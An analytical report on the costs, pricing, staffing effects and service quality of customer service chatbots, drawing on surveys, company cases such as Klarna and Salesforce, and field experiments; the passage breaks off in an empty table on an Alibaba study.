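ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide*, which draws on surveys of 207 US organisations, puts the average cost of an inbound call at $7.20. That is 47% more than an email (about $4.90) and 23% more than a web chat (about $5.85). The 2024 edition put a call at $6.91 and a chat at about $5.36, so the cost of a chat rose by 9% between the two editions and that of a call by 4%. Chat costs may have risen faster because software took over the easiest chats and left staff with the longer ones, or because the two surveys reached different organisations.

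Most of this cost is pay, and much of the pay covers time that staff don't spend with customers. ContactBabel's 2025 guide found that they spent 49.6% of their time talking on the phone and 7.6% on emails and web chats. The rest went on writing up calls, waiting for the next one, paperwork, training and other tasks. If an employee costs $30 an hour, a six-minute conversation costs $3 in itself, but $5.24 with its share of the other time. Supervisors, software, office space and recruitment add to that. If many staff leave each year, the company also keeps paying new recruits for weeks before they can take calls.

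Gartner's estimate is much higher. Its *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives a median of $13.50 per contact for phone, chat and email, and $1.84 for self-service. Gartner found that phone, chat and email cost about the same. Gartner and ContactBabel probably include different overheads and survey different kinds of company. A company estimating what a chatbot would save should therefore use its own costs, since the choice between these two benchmarks alone can double the answer.

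An older Gartner poll (2019) found that live channels cost an average of $8.01 per contact and self-service about $0.10. The self-service figure was for channels such as company websites and mobile apps, so it is closer to the cost of someone reading a help page than to that of a chatbot conversation. Live service was 80 times as expensive as self-service in 2019 but only about seven times as expensive in 2024. Gartner most likely changed what it counted, because websites can't have become 18 times as expensive to run in five years.

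### What sellers charge

Chatbot sellers charge for different things, so their prices are hard to compare. Fin, the chatbot company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 per "outcome", according to its *Get the #1 AI Agent*. An outcome is usually a resolution, whether confirmed or assumed. It can also be a handover to an employee, if the client has set up a procedure that ends in one. The client then pays both Fin's fee and the employee for the same contact. Fin does not charge for ordinary escalations.

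Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists two ways to pay for the same customer-facing AI agent, either a flat $2 per conversation or $0.10 for each action the agent takes. In Salesforce's example, a customer asks about an order, and the agent takes two actions, identifying the customer and looking up the order. That conversation costs $0.20 under the per-action plan and $2 under the per-conversation plan. The per-conversation plan is cheaper only when a conversation takes more than 20 actions. A company can't combine the two plans in one account. Phone calls cost more per action. In Salesforce's example, 300 calls about changing a reservation cost $180 a month, or $0.60 each, before any charges for other Salesforce services.

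Zendesk doesn't publish a price per resolution. It tells companies to ask its sales team and warns that the prices on its sample invoices are placeholders. Its plans include a resolution allowance of $2 to $10 a month for each employee with an account, up to $5,000 a year. A company with 20 such employees on one of the more expensive plans would get $200 a month, enough for about 200 resolutions at Fin's price. Zendesk says that only verified resolutions use up the allowance.

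The table applies these prices to the example's 10,000 conversations, of which the chatbot contained 7,000 and solved 4,500. It assumes that no handover was of the kind Fin charges for, and that each conversation needed two actions from Salesforce's agent.

| Pricing plan | Price | Monthly bill | Bill per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, per outcome | $0.99 | $5,940 to $6,930 | $1.32 to $1.54 |
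| Salesforce, per conversation | $2.00 | $20,000 | $4.44 |
| Salesforce, per action | $0.10 | $2,000 | $0.44 |
| Zendesk, per verified resolution | not published | – | – |

Fin's bill includes up to $1,485 for the 1,500 customers who gave up. Still, a seller paid per outcome has more reason to improve its chatbot than one paid per conversation, which earns the same whether the chatbot succeeds or fails.

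In June 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. The deal would put every product with a published price in the table under one owner, so these prices may not stay independent for long.

### What the price leaves out

Before using a chatbot, a company has to connect it to customer records and set rules for what it may do. Someone then has to update the help pages whenever a product or policy changes, check samples of conversations for mistakes, and find out why customers are asking for a person. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* also lists the software that coordinates the chatbot's steps, the controls on its behaviour and the system that finds the right documents. Chatbot sellers include some of this in their price, but the company still has to tell them about changes such as a new returns policy.

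The example assumes a full cost of $1.50 per conversation, or $15,000 a month. Fin's fees account for around $6,500 of that. The remaining $8,500 or so might pay for some extra software and one employee to look after the chatbot.

Most of that $8,500 would stay the same if the company had fewer customers. With 1,000 conversations a month, it would come to $8.50 per conversation, more than the $6 per contact that the example assumes for an employee. If 60% of conversations needed no person, the company would need about 2,900 conversations a month to break even. A small firm would spend less on upkeep, and its owner might do the work unpaid, but the calculation helps explain why so few very small businesses have chatbots.

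### From a 45% saving to 12%

If every customer tries the chatbot first, the company's saving is

saving per contact = a × h − b,

where *a* is the share of contacts that then need no person, *h* is the cost of having a person handle a contact, and *b* is the chatbot's full cost per conversation. The company pays *b* every time, including when the chatbot fails and an employee has to start again. It therefore breaks even when *a* equals *b* divided by *h*. With *h* at $6 and *b* at $1.50, that is 25%.

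The table shows how the answer changes as the calculation includes more of what happens to the 10,000 customers. Their return visits add to the cost but don't count as new contacts.

| What the calculation includes | Chatbot | Staff | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | – | 10,000 × $6 | $60,000 | – |
| All 7,000 contained conversations need no person | $15,000 | 3,000 × $6 | $33,000 | 45% per contact |
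| 1,000 of those customers come back to staff | $15,000 | 4,000 × $6 | $39,000 | 35% per contact |
| Only solved problems count (8,500) | $15,000 | 4,000 × $6 | $39,000, or $4.59 each | 24% per solved problem |
| Staff's contacts also cost 25% more | $15,000 | 4,000 × $7.50 | $45,000, or $5.29 each | 12% per solved problem |

The fall from 35% to 24% comes entirely from the 1,500 customers who gave up. The company spends nothing more on serving them. Whether they matter to it financially depends on whether they buy from it again, which a service budget doesn't record.

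The comparison slightly understates the chatbot's saving because it assumes that staff solve every problem they receive. If they solved only 90%, the final saving would be 17%.

The 25% in the last row is a cautious assumption. In the bank trial by Stoianov and colleagues, operator time fell by much less than the share of conversations reaching an operator, so the remaining conversations must have taken about a third longer on average. With that increase, the saving per solved problem in the example would be 8%.

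Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, derive the same effect from queueing theory. If *s* is the average time an employee spends on a question, β the share of questions left to people and s_β the average time those take, the same staff can serve up to

s / (β × s_β)

times as many customers without making them wait longer. In the example, where 40% of contacts go to staff and take 25% longer, the answer is exactly two. If those contacts took no longer than the average, it would be two and a half. The result depends on the chatbot quickly recognising questions it can't answer, which real chatbots often fail to do.

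Oshrat and colleagues also tested such a system, using a computer game about repairing PCs. One operator served 18 players with a chatbot and 11 without one, with similar waits. Only one player in each session was a real person, and the others were simulated from data on how long people had needed help.

A company can save staff time by passing on the details a customer has already given, so that the employee who takes over from the chatbot doesn't have to ask for them again. This saves four minutes per customer on average, according to Gartner (2023). For the 3,000 customers handed over in the example, that would be 200 hours a month. The four-minute figure comes from a customer survey, and customers with simple problems may be more likely to have a smooth handover, so the true saving could be smaller.

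Two other assumptions matter even more. One is that all 10,000 customers would otherwise have contacted an employee. In the last row, the company spends $45,000 with the chatbot, which would also pay for staff to handle 7,500 contacts at $6 each. If more than 2,500 of the customers would never have contacted an employee, the company spends more with the chatbot than without it, although it also helps more people.

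The saving also depends on where the staff are. With offshore staff at $3 per contact and the same 25% increase for harder cases, the company would spend $30,000 a month with or without the chatbot, but each solved problem would cost 18% more with it. At Gartner's median of $13.50 per contact, each solved problem would cost 28% less with the chatbot. A bank with employees in Chicago and a retailer that uses a call centre in Manila could therefore buy the same chatbot and see the same resolution rate, but disagree about whether it was worth the money.

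### When to use a chatbot, people or both

The formula treats the chatbot's quality as fixed, but a company can pay to improve it. Dada and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the company chooses how good to make its chatbot and how many staff to keep. The first line of service can be employees, a chatbot or both. These "gatekeepers" solve what they can and pass the rest to an expert whose time costs more. The company also decides whether an employee whose first attempt fails should try again or pass the customer on. Customers choose the chatbot, an employee or neither, based on the expected wait, the chance of being passed on and how they feel about dealing with software.

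The chatbot's cost in the model is

k × (100p)^m,

where *p* is the share of requests it resolves, and *k* and *m* determine how expensive it is to train. With *m* at 2.6, the lower of the two values tested, doubling the share of requests resolved multiplies the cost by about six. With *m* at 3, it multiplies the cost by eight. Costs rise this steeply because the questions left to train it on are ever rarer.

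The table gives the most profitable arrangement in each of 12 scenarios. The number of employees includes only the first line, and the percentage is the share of requests the chatbot resolves.

| Cost of training the chatbot | Low wages | Medium wages | High wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, rising slowly | 2 employees, 83% | no employees, 90% | no employees, 90% |
| High, rising slowly | 3 employees, 52% | 1 employee, 56% | no employees, 59% |
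| Low, rising quickly | 4 employees, 28% | 2 employees, 29% | 1 employee, 29% |
| High, rising quickly | 7 employees, no chatbot | 2 employees, 21% | 1 employee, 21% |

In eight of the 12 scenarios, the company does best with both a chatbot and human agents. A chatbot alone is best in three, where training it is relatively cheap or wages are high, though human experts still handle the 10% to 41% of requests it can't resolve. In the remaining scenario, which combines low wages with the most expensive training, the company does best without a chatbot.

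The company gains almost as much by using the chatbot to improve its service as by using it to cut staff. With medium wages and a training cost that starts low but rises quickly, the most profitable arrangement without a chatbot is three employees who pass on every customer they can't help at the first attempt, which earns 1.70 per period. Adding a chatbot raises the profit to 2.40. Changing only the number of employees can then raise it to 2.76, while keeping all three and having them see each problem through raises it to 2.70. The best arrangement with a chatbot, two employees who see problems through, earns 2.82, so keeping the third employee costs about 4% of the profit. A chatbot with no first-line staff earns only 2.11.

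Dada and colleagues chose the model's wages, costs and success rates for illustration and didn't measure them at a real company. The result about better service also depends on the company earning money for every request it resolves, as an outsourced help desk does when its clients pay for each case. A shop earns nothing extra when a customer asks about a late parcel, so attracting more such questions would only add to its costs.

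Pricing has also changed. In the model, a company pays to develop its chatbot and can then use it as much as it likes. Dada and colleagues based this on interviews from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. If a company pays Fin $0.99 per outcome, its bill doubles when the number of resolutions doubles, instead of rising six or eight times. The company still has to write the documents for the rarer questions, though, so its own staff costs probably rise steeply. The model also assumes that every customer who gets through has their problem solved in the end, which leaves out customers like the 1,500 who gave up.

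### Savings in forecasts and in budgets

Many published savings are calculated for imaginary companies. One of Forrester's *Total Economic Impact* studies, which it produces for sellers, describes a composite Zendesk customer whose AI agents resolve 30% of inquiries, mostly simple ones such as order tracking and opening hours. Forrester values this at $6.5 million over three years. That is the benefit before subtracting what the company spent on the chatbot, so it corresponds to *a* × *h* in the formula. Forrester also assumes that every automated resolution spares an employee the work. The study lists a lower rate of contacts as a separate benefit worth $10.3 million, which is easy to mistake for part of the chatbot's savings.

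Real budgets show little sign of large savings so far. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while overall service budgets had grown by 2%. Kim Hedlin, a Gartner analyst, says that leaders are paying for AI with money that used to go on labour and overheads. If AI had been 10% of a typical budget, all other spending would have had to fall by about 2%. At 5% or less, the budget increase would have covered the extra AI spending without cuts.

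Chatbots may have saved money even where budgets stayed flat, because companies may have dealt with many more customers for the same money. Gartner's announcement doesn't give the number of contacts. But if companies were typically saving 45% on each contact, their budgets would have stayed level only if contacts had risen by about 80%, or if they had spent the savings on something else.

In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that more than half of service organisations would double their technology spending by 2028 without an equal cut in staff costs. Emily Potosky, another Gartner analyst, says of companies that have cut service staff, "They're cutting agents to fund AI." If she is right, some of the labour savings that companies attribute to chatbots come from job cuts made to pay for the chatbots.

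### Will chatbots get cheaper?

Gartner expects resolving a customer's issue with generative AI to cost more than $3 by 2030. This seems to contradict *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

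Gartner gives three reasons for its forecast: data centres are becoming more expensive, AI companies will stop selling below cost to win customers, and businesses will give AI harder cases, which need more computing and better-paid specialists. The end of below-cost pricing is also central to Fisher's argument in *AI's Broken Promise* (2026).

Epoch AI's estimate is a strong objection to the point about subsidies. If a seller loses money on today's simple questions, a 13-fold fall in costs would turn the loss into a profit within a year, without raising prices. The estimate is less relevant to harder cases, because it measures the cost of doing the same task equally well. A company that moves from order tracking to billing disputes is giving the chatbot a different task, which may need a newer model that works through many more steps.

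The cost of the model is also only one part of the total. Suppose it makes up $0.30 of the $1.50 in the example. A 13-fold fall in the model's cost would reduce the total to about $1.22, and no further fall could take it below $1.20, because the company would still pay for upkeep, checking and the seller's other costs. The saving per contact would rise only from 35% to 40%.

Sellers also don't have to pass on their lower costs. Salesforce (2025) charged $2 per conversation and $0.10 per action in May 2025, and its current list prices are the same. Companies may be getting better answers for their money, or Salesforce may be keeping the savings. As long as the alternative is an employee at $6 or more, a seller has little reason to set prices close to its computing costs.

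For a simple question, then, $3 looks too high. A $0.20 order lookup would have to become 15 times as expensive while the technology behind it gets cheaper. An average of $3 across all questions, with every cost included, would be much less surprising, because the company in the example already spends $3.33 per solved problem ($15,000 a month for 4,500 problems). Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement which costs it includes or what it counts as a resolution, so the forecast could come true just because more costs are included or fewer conversations count as resolved.

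New laws could reduce the saving even if the chatbot gets cheaper. Gartner also predicts that by 2028, rules giving customers a right to a human will increase the number of contacts staff handle by 30%. In the example, staff would then handle 5,200 contacts instead of 4,000, and the saving per contact would fall from 35% to 23%. Gartner adds that companies might have to rehire employees, possibly on higher pay, which would reduce the saving further.

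## Have companies cut staff because of chatbots?

About a fifth of customer service leaders say their organisation has cut staff because of AI, a share that barely changed between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. Companies that made cuts reduced their service staff by about a sixth on average. Many more are reducing staff by not replacing people who leave, and some buy less work from outsourcing firms, so jobs can disappear without an announced layoff.

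### One survey, two percentages

Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in autumn 2025 and found that 20% had reduced their service staff because of AI. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. In April, Gartner (2026) announced that 31% had laid off staff in response to AI or planned to do so by the first quarter of 2027. Both figures appear to come from the same survey, so the difference between them probably doesn't show that cuts rose between the two announcements.

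The 20% covers cuts that had already happened, by any method, so it would include companies that simply didn't replace people who left. The 31% covers only layoffs, but includes ones that companies were still planning and may never make.

The April announcement also reports that 63% of leaders were gradually reducing frontline staff through attrition (not replacing people who leave). That figure and the 55% who reported stable staffing add up to 118%, so at least 18% of leaders must have given both answers. Those leaders may have only just started reducing staff, or may have been describing a plan. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025) reports that more than 80% expected to reduce their service staff eventually.

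Few of those expected cuts have happened so far. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a newer Gartner survey of 275 leaders, 21% of whom had cut staff because of AI. Samples this small have a margin of error of four or five points, so the share could have risen or fallen slightly since 2025. A dash in the table means Gartner's published results give no figure.

| What service leaders reported | September–October 2025 | July–August 2026 |
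|---|---|---|
| Have cut service staff because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| Have made or are planning layoffs because of AI | 31% | – |
| Use forced reductions | – | 20% |
| Are shrinking gradually through attrition | 63% | – |
| Have a hiring freeze | – | 45% |
| Are moving staff into different service roles | 75% | 71% |
| Are hiring or have hired specialists for AI | 42% | more than half |

In the 2026 survey, the 21% of companies that cut service staff because of AI cut an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If those companies were typical in size, the cuts amount to about 3.5% of all service staff at the companies surveyed (21% of 16.7%). The true share could be quite different if the cuts were concentrated at the largest companies.

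All these figures depend on managers' opinions about what caused a cut. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said in February 2026 that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent staff cuts.

### Are companies rehiring?

In the same announcement, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. There is little evidence for this so far. In the summer survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months.

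Ross takes these as early support for the forecast. If all of the 7% were among the 21% that had cut staff because of AI, a third of those companies would already have rehired. But the published result refers to "previous reductions" in general, so some companies may have cut staff in a downturn and rehired when business improved. The 7% is also only about 19 of the 275 companies, and some of the planned rehiring could happen after 2027.

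The forecast also counts companies rather than people, so a company that cut 100 jobs and brought back two people would count as having rehired. In October, Gartner (2026) published a forecast that does count people and isn't limited to customer service. It predicted that 30% of employees replaced by AI would be rehired by 2029 unless organisations overhauled their workforce planning. The two forecasts are compatible: if ten companies each cut 100 jobs and five of them later rehired 60 people each, half the companies would have rehired, but only 30% of the jobs would have been refilled.

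Disappointing results may lead to more rehiring. Gibson reports in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (2026) that only 4% of service organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI.

### Klarna and the 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in early 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna bought its customer service from outside suppliers, so the agents were not Klarna employees. He said the company had needed about 3,000 agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000".

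The chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, but 700 agents are only 23% of 3,000. The difference is probably because the chatbot took the shortest chats, such as those from customers asking whether they had paid. Human agents may also have been answering phone calls and emails. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer from outside the company, tested the chatbot and found that it recited documents accurately and passed him to a person quickly.

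Siemiatkowski put the saving at $40 million, or about $57,000 per agent. The figure was Klarna's forecast of how much less it would pay its suppliers that year than it had budgeted.

Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Shibu (2025), in *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. News reports often connect this fall with the 700 agents, but outsourced agents were never part of that workforce. The trade publication Customer Experience Dive attributes an even larger fall, from 7,000 to 3,000, to AI. The 7,000 probably dates from before Klarna laid off about 800 people in 2022. Siemiatkowski told CBS that those layoffs followed a change in investor sentiment, included no customer service agents and had nothing to do with the chatbot.

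Klarna could have halved its workforce without further layoffs. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski puts natural attrition at about 20% a year. A company that starts with 5,527 employees, loses 20% a year and replaces nobody has about 2,830 after three years, close to Klarna's actual figure. AI may have made it possible to manage without replacements, but the fall in headcount doesn't show how much of the departed employees' work AI took over.

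In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had lowered quality by focusing too much on cost, and that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new recruits so far were two freelance agents. Klarna was still not replacing employees who left and described itself as "very much still AI-first", though many headlines presented Siemiatkowski's remarks as the end of its experiment.

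The plan was mainly to change how Klarna hired its human agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped freelancers working from home on their own schedule would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna was outsourcing. So Klarna still relied on thousands of people for customer service a year after the chatbot's launch.

By November 2025, Klarna was claiming that the chatbot did the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700, a figure Computer Weekly attributes to the *Guardian*. In early 2026, Siemiatkowski called the freelance scheme, which recruits Klarna customers as agents, a success. He also said he planned to reduce outsourcing in the long term and expected Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030.

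Klarna's accounts show that the company has become more efficient, but not how much the chatbot contributed. Klarna reported that its operating expenses fell by 8% from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, while revenue roughly doubled. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports that operating costs rose 16% from a year earlier, partly because of marketing around the football World Cup, while active customers rose 8%. These totals don't separate out customer service, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the claim about 853 staff.

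### Salesforce, Commonwealth Bank and Verizon

Salesforce had a much larger reduction among its own employees. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that the company had reduced its support workforce from about 9,000 to about 5,000, Customer Experience Dive reports. Benioff credited AI agents. Salesforce sells these agents, and good results in its own support department help sell them, so he had a reason to give AI as much credit as possible.

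The fall of 4,000 includes unfilled vacancies and transfers as well as any layoffs. Salesforce told reporters in September 2025 that its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to fill every vacancy, and that it had moved hundreds of support staff into jobs such as sales and professional services. This explains only part of the fall. At an attrition rate of 20% a year, a department that replaced nobody would take more than two and a half years to shrink from 9,000 to 5,000, but Salesforce had launched its AI agents less than a year earlier. Either its attrition was much higher, the reduction began before the launch, or more people were moved or dismissed than the company's statement suggests.

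Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a smaller cut within weeks. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision at the national workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees choose whether to stay.

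The bank's own figure, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week, was too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. Someone who spends half of a 38-hour week on six-minute calls answers about 190, so the bot would have saved the work of 10 or 11 people. To fill 45 jobs, the calls it took would have had to last about 26 minutes each, and a new bot is more likely to take the short ones.

Verizon, the American telecoms company, is a weaker example of replacing staff with chatbots. In November 2025 it announced more than 13,000 job cuts across the company and said it would spend less on outsourced labour, but it didn't attribute the cuts to a customer service chatbot in the announcement. Its chief executive, Dan Schulman, blamed a cost structure that limited what Verizon could invest in its customers.

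*Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI Has Turned Live Chat* (Sohail, 2026) claims that Verizon has replaced its live chat staff with AI. The article relies on one Reddit thread and gives no staff numbers. The customer who started the thread complained that a reply sounded like ChatGPT, but also referred to the sender as "the rep", so an employee may have pasted in a reply that an AI assistant had suggested. The thread may be evidence that Verizon uses AI in live chat, but it does not show how many people work there.

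### How jobs disappear without layoffs

Attrition can reduce a workforce as much as a large round of layoffs. Melissa Fletcher, who worked on Gartner's 2025 survey, said some leaders had told the firm that AI let them stop filling vacancies. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, a hiring freeze cuts the workforce by 16.7%, the average reduction in the 2026 survey, in about ten months. The freeze leaves fewer openings for applicants, though no current employee loses a job because of it.

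A hiring freeze can also make AI look responsible for a cut it didn't cause. A company that needs to save money may stop hiring, accept longer queues and point to its new chatbot when asked why the department is smaller. Potosky has argued that some companies also cut staff to pay for AI before it can do those employees' work.

When a company outsources customer service, any job cuts appear in the contractor's records. If Klarna needs 700 fewer outsourced agents, its own headcount doesn't change, so a survey of its employee numbers would miss the reduction. Siemiatkowski has said that nobody lost a job because the outsourcing firms moved the agents to other clients. That may be true, but those firms would know better than Klarna does, and his claim is less likely to hold if many clients need fewer agents at the same time.

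Klarna's 2024 announcement sent shares in Teleperformance, a large call centre company, sharply down, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). The fall suggests that investors expected lower profits, but it doesn't show that any agents had lost their jobs. In the Philippines, where outsourcing is a major employer, the industry association IBPAP counted about 1.82 million workers in 2024, up from about 1.7 million in 2023. The industry was still adding workers more than a year after ChatGPT's release, but the total includes IT and back-office work, and most companies had yet to try AI agents.

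The evidence is clearer for freelancers. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) describes an earlier study by Stevens of companies that hired people through online marketplaces. The companies that had relied most on freelancers later adopted AI more intensively and spent less on freelancers. For every dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent only about three cents more on AI. The study covered freelance work in general, so it doesn't show that customer service agents fared the same way.

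Growing demand also hides substitution. Suppose a company has 100 service staff and a chatbot handles a fifth of their work. If contacts grow by 25%, the company still needs 100 people. It would belong to the 55% in Gartner's survey with stable staffing and more customers, although it would have needed 125 people without the chatbot. If contacts instead fell by 20% because sales were poor, the company would need only 80 people even if the chatbot did nothing. A manager under pressure to show results from AI might still credit the chatbot with the reduction.

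### What employment data show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024 and projected that their number would fall by about 5% by 2034, or roughly half a percent a year. The cuts in Gartner's 2026 survey, about 3.5% of service staff in 18 months, would be more than four times as fast, though hiring elsewhere would offset some of them. The Bureau expected around 340,000 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who retire or change occupation, so employment can fall for a decade without many layoffs.

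The Census Bureau found AI-related job cuts at only 2% of American firms, but most firms are small and have no customer service department to cut.

The data look worst for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier estimated the gap at about 16%, using records from the payroll company ADP. The exposed jobs include software development as well as customer service, so neither figure measures the fall in young customer service staff alone. Such a gap can open when companies hire fewer beginners, as they would during a hiring freeze.

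Exposure measures how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, so two banks with identical jobs get the same score even if only one has bought any AI. Kharazian and colleagues therefore looked at what companies spend on AI. They matched payments made through Ramp, which provides business cards and pays bills, with staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. Their data cover 21,559 American firms.

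Kharazian and colleagues counted a firm as adopting AI once it had spent at least $100 a month on it for three months in a row. They divided these firms by their monthly AI spending per employee over the first three months and called the top third "high-intensity". They then compared each firm with others in the same group that adopted AI later. Employment at the high-intensity firms was 10.2% higher over the two years after adoption, and customer service was among the areas that grew. There was no detectable change in employment at the other firms.

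This is good evidence that buying AI doesn't usually lead a company to shrink, but it is much weaker evidence about chatbots. Kharazian and colleagues count spending on products such as language models, coding tools and image generators, and their list doesn't mention customer service chatbots. A shop whose only AI purchase is a Zendesk chatbot could therefore count as a non-adopter. A client's staff numbers also exclude outsourced agents, so Klarna's reduction of 700 wouldn't appear. In addition, adopters were already growing faster than other firms before they adopted AI. Comparing them with later adopters reduces that problem, but a firm may start spending heavily on AI just when it expects to expand.

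Both results can be right, because employment in an occupation can fall even while it grows at the companies that use the most AI. Entry-level employment rose by 12% at the high-intensity firms, but if those firms took customers from slower rivals, the rivals may have hired fewer beginners.

### The assistant that helped beginners most

In the best-documented case of AI in customer service, customers still dealt only with people. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions for a company that sells business software. An AI assistant read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

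The company introduced the assistant gradually, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average, mainly because agents worked faster. Kharazian and colleagues summarise the result as a 14% increase in "resolution rates". The 14% comes from an earlier version of the study, and the wording misleadingly suggests that agents solved a larger share of problems.

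The least experienced and least skilled agents gained most, at roughly 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. This is probably because the assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so it suggested methods that were new to beginners but that the best agents already used. Beginners seem to have learned from the suggestions, because they still worked faster during outages, when there were none.

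Customers also treated the agents better. They were more polite and asked for a manager less often, perhaps because the replies were clearer.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond didn't measure the effect on the number of jobs. Staff who resolve 15% more problems an hour can do the same work in 13% fewer hours, so the company may have needed fewer of them. An assistant could raise or lower demand for beginners. It makes them more productive, which is a reason to hire them instead of experienced staff, but it also shortens their training, so a company can keep fewer of them in reserve. The gap in employment among young workers suggests that making beginners more productive has not been enough to protect their jobs, though customer service is only one of the occupations included in that gap.

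## Are customers served as well?

When shoppers ask a question before buying, they buy about as much with a chatbot's help as with a person's, and more than with no help. Chatbots do less well in after-sales service. In a large experiment at Alibaba, customers whose chats went to an AI agent were no more likely to come back with the same problem than customers who dealt with staff, but they rated the service 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers do worst when the chatbot can't solve their problem and a person takes over only after the customer has become frustrated.

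### Buying from a chatbot

The best-known early experiment, by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Customers who didn't know they were talking to software bought as often as those called by proficient workers, and four times as often as those called by inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases fell less when the chatbot identified itself later, or when customers had used AI before.

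That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the calls followed a tight script, used software that predates today's language models, and went to customers who hadn't asked for them. Someone who opens a chat to ask whether a sofa comes in green wants an answer, and so has less reason to end the conversation.

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought from a large cross-border online retailer. In September and October 2023, 44,614 shoppers contacted the retailer with such questions. The retailer kept its staff for problems after the sale, so a third of these shoppers got an automatic message that no customer service was available. The other two-thirds got the chatbot, which ran on a language model. Shoppers who got the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average because more of them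 bought something (about 7%, compared with 6%). Those who bought spent no more than buyers in the other group.

The 16.3% comes from comparing a chatbot with no service, and the automatic message may have annoyed some shoppers so much that they left. Fang and colleagues therefore ran further comparisons and found the chatbot's service comparable to that of human agents. Shoppers who had the chatbot with a person as backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, though this result is weak (p < 0.1) and could be due to chance. Two of the researchers were consultants to the retailer at the time, and a third worked for it.

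A chatbot could also raise sales by talking people into buying things they don't want. Fang and colleagues checked for this by following purchases for a year and found no increase in returns.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the most direct comparison from 2026, tested Javo, a sales chatbot made and sold by the company Tannenbaum runs. It reports no independent review of the statistics. Twenty websites, mostly for hotels, holiday rentals and furniture shops, randomly showed visitors either the site's usual live chat with staff or Javo, which introduced itself as an AI. Among visitors who started a conversation during staffed hours, 11.26% of those who chatted with Javo and 11.20% of those who chatted with staff went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5% in favour of the staff to 6% in favour of Javo.

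This comparison shows no sign of the 80% penalty that Luo and colleagues found. But before writing anything, visitors saw that they would be talking to an AI, so people who dislike chatbots could choose not to start a chat, and the comparison leaves out anyone who didn't start one. Tannenbaum acknowledges that the two groups may differ for this reason.

### Complaints at Alibaba

Customers who contact a shop after a sale often want something it would rather not give them, such as a refund. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied after-sales service on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 service workers into two groups. In one, an AI agent answered standard requests while a worker supervised and could take over. In the other, people answered everything. Alibaba's system labelled the chats in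 both groups as suitable or unsuitable for AI, which let the researchers compare the same kinds of request. It labelled only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats suitable.

In those chats, the AI agent reduced the average length by 16.8% and had no detectable effect on how many customers made contact again about the same issue within seven days. Ratings fell by 0.412 points. The table shows how these effects varied with what happened in the chat. Each row compares the AI agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

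| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
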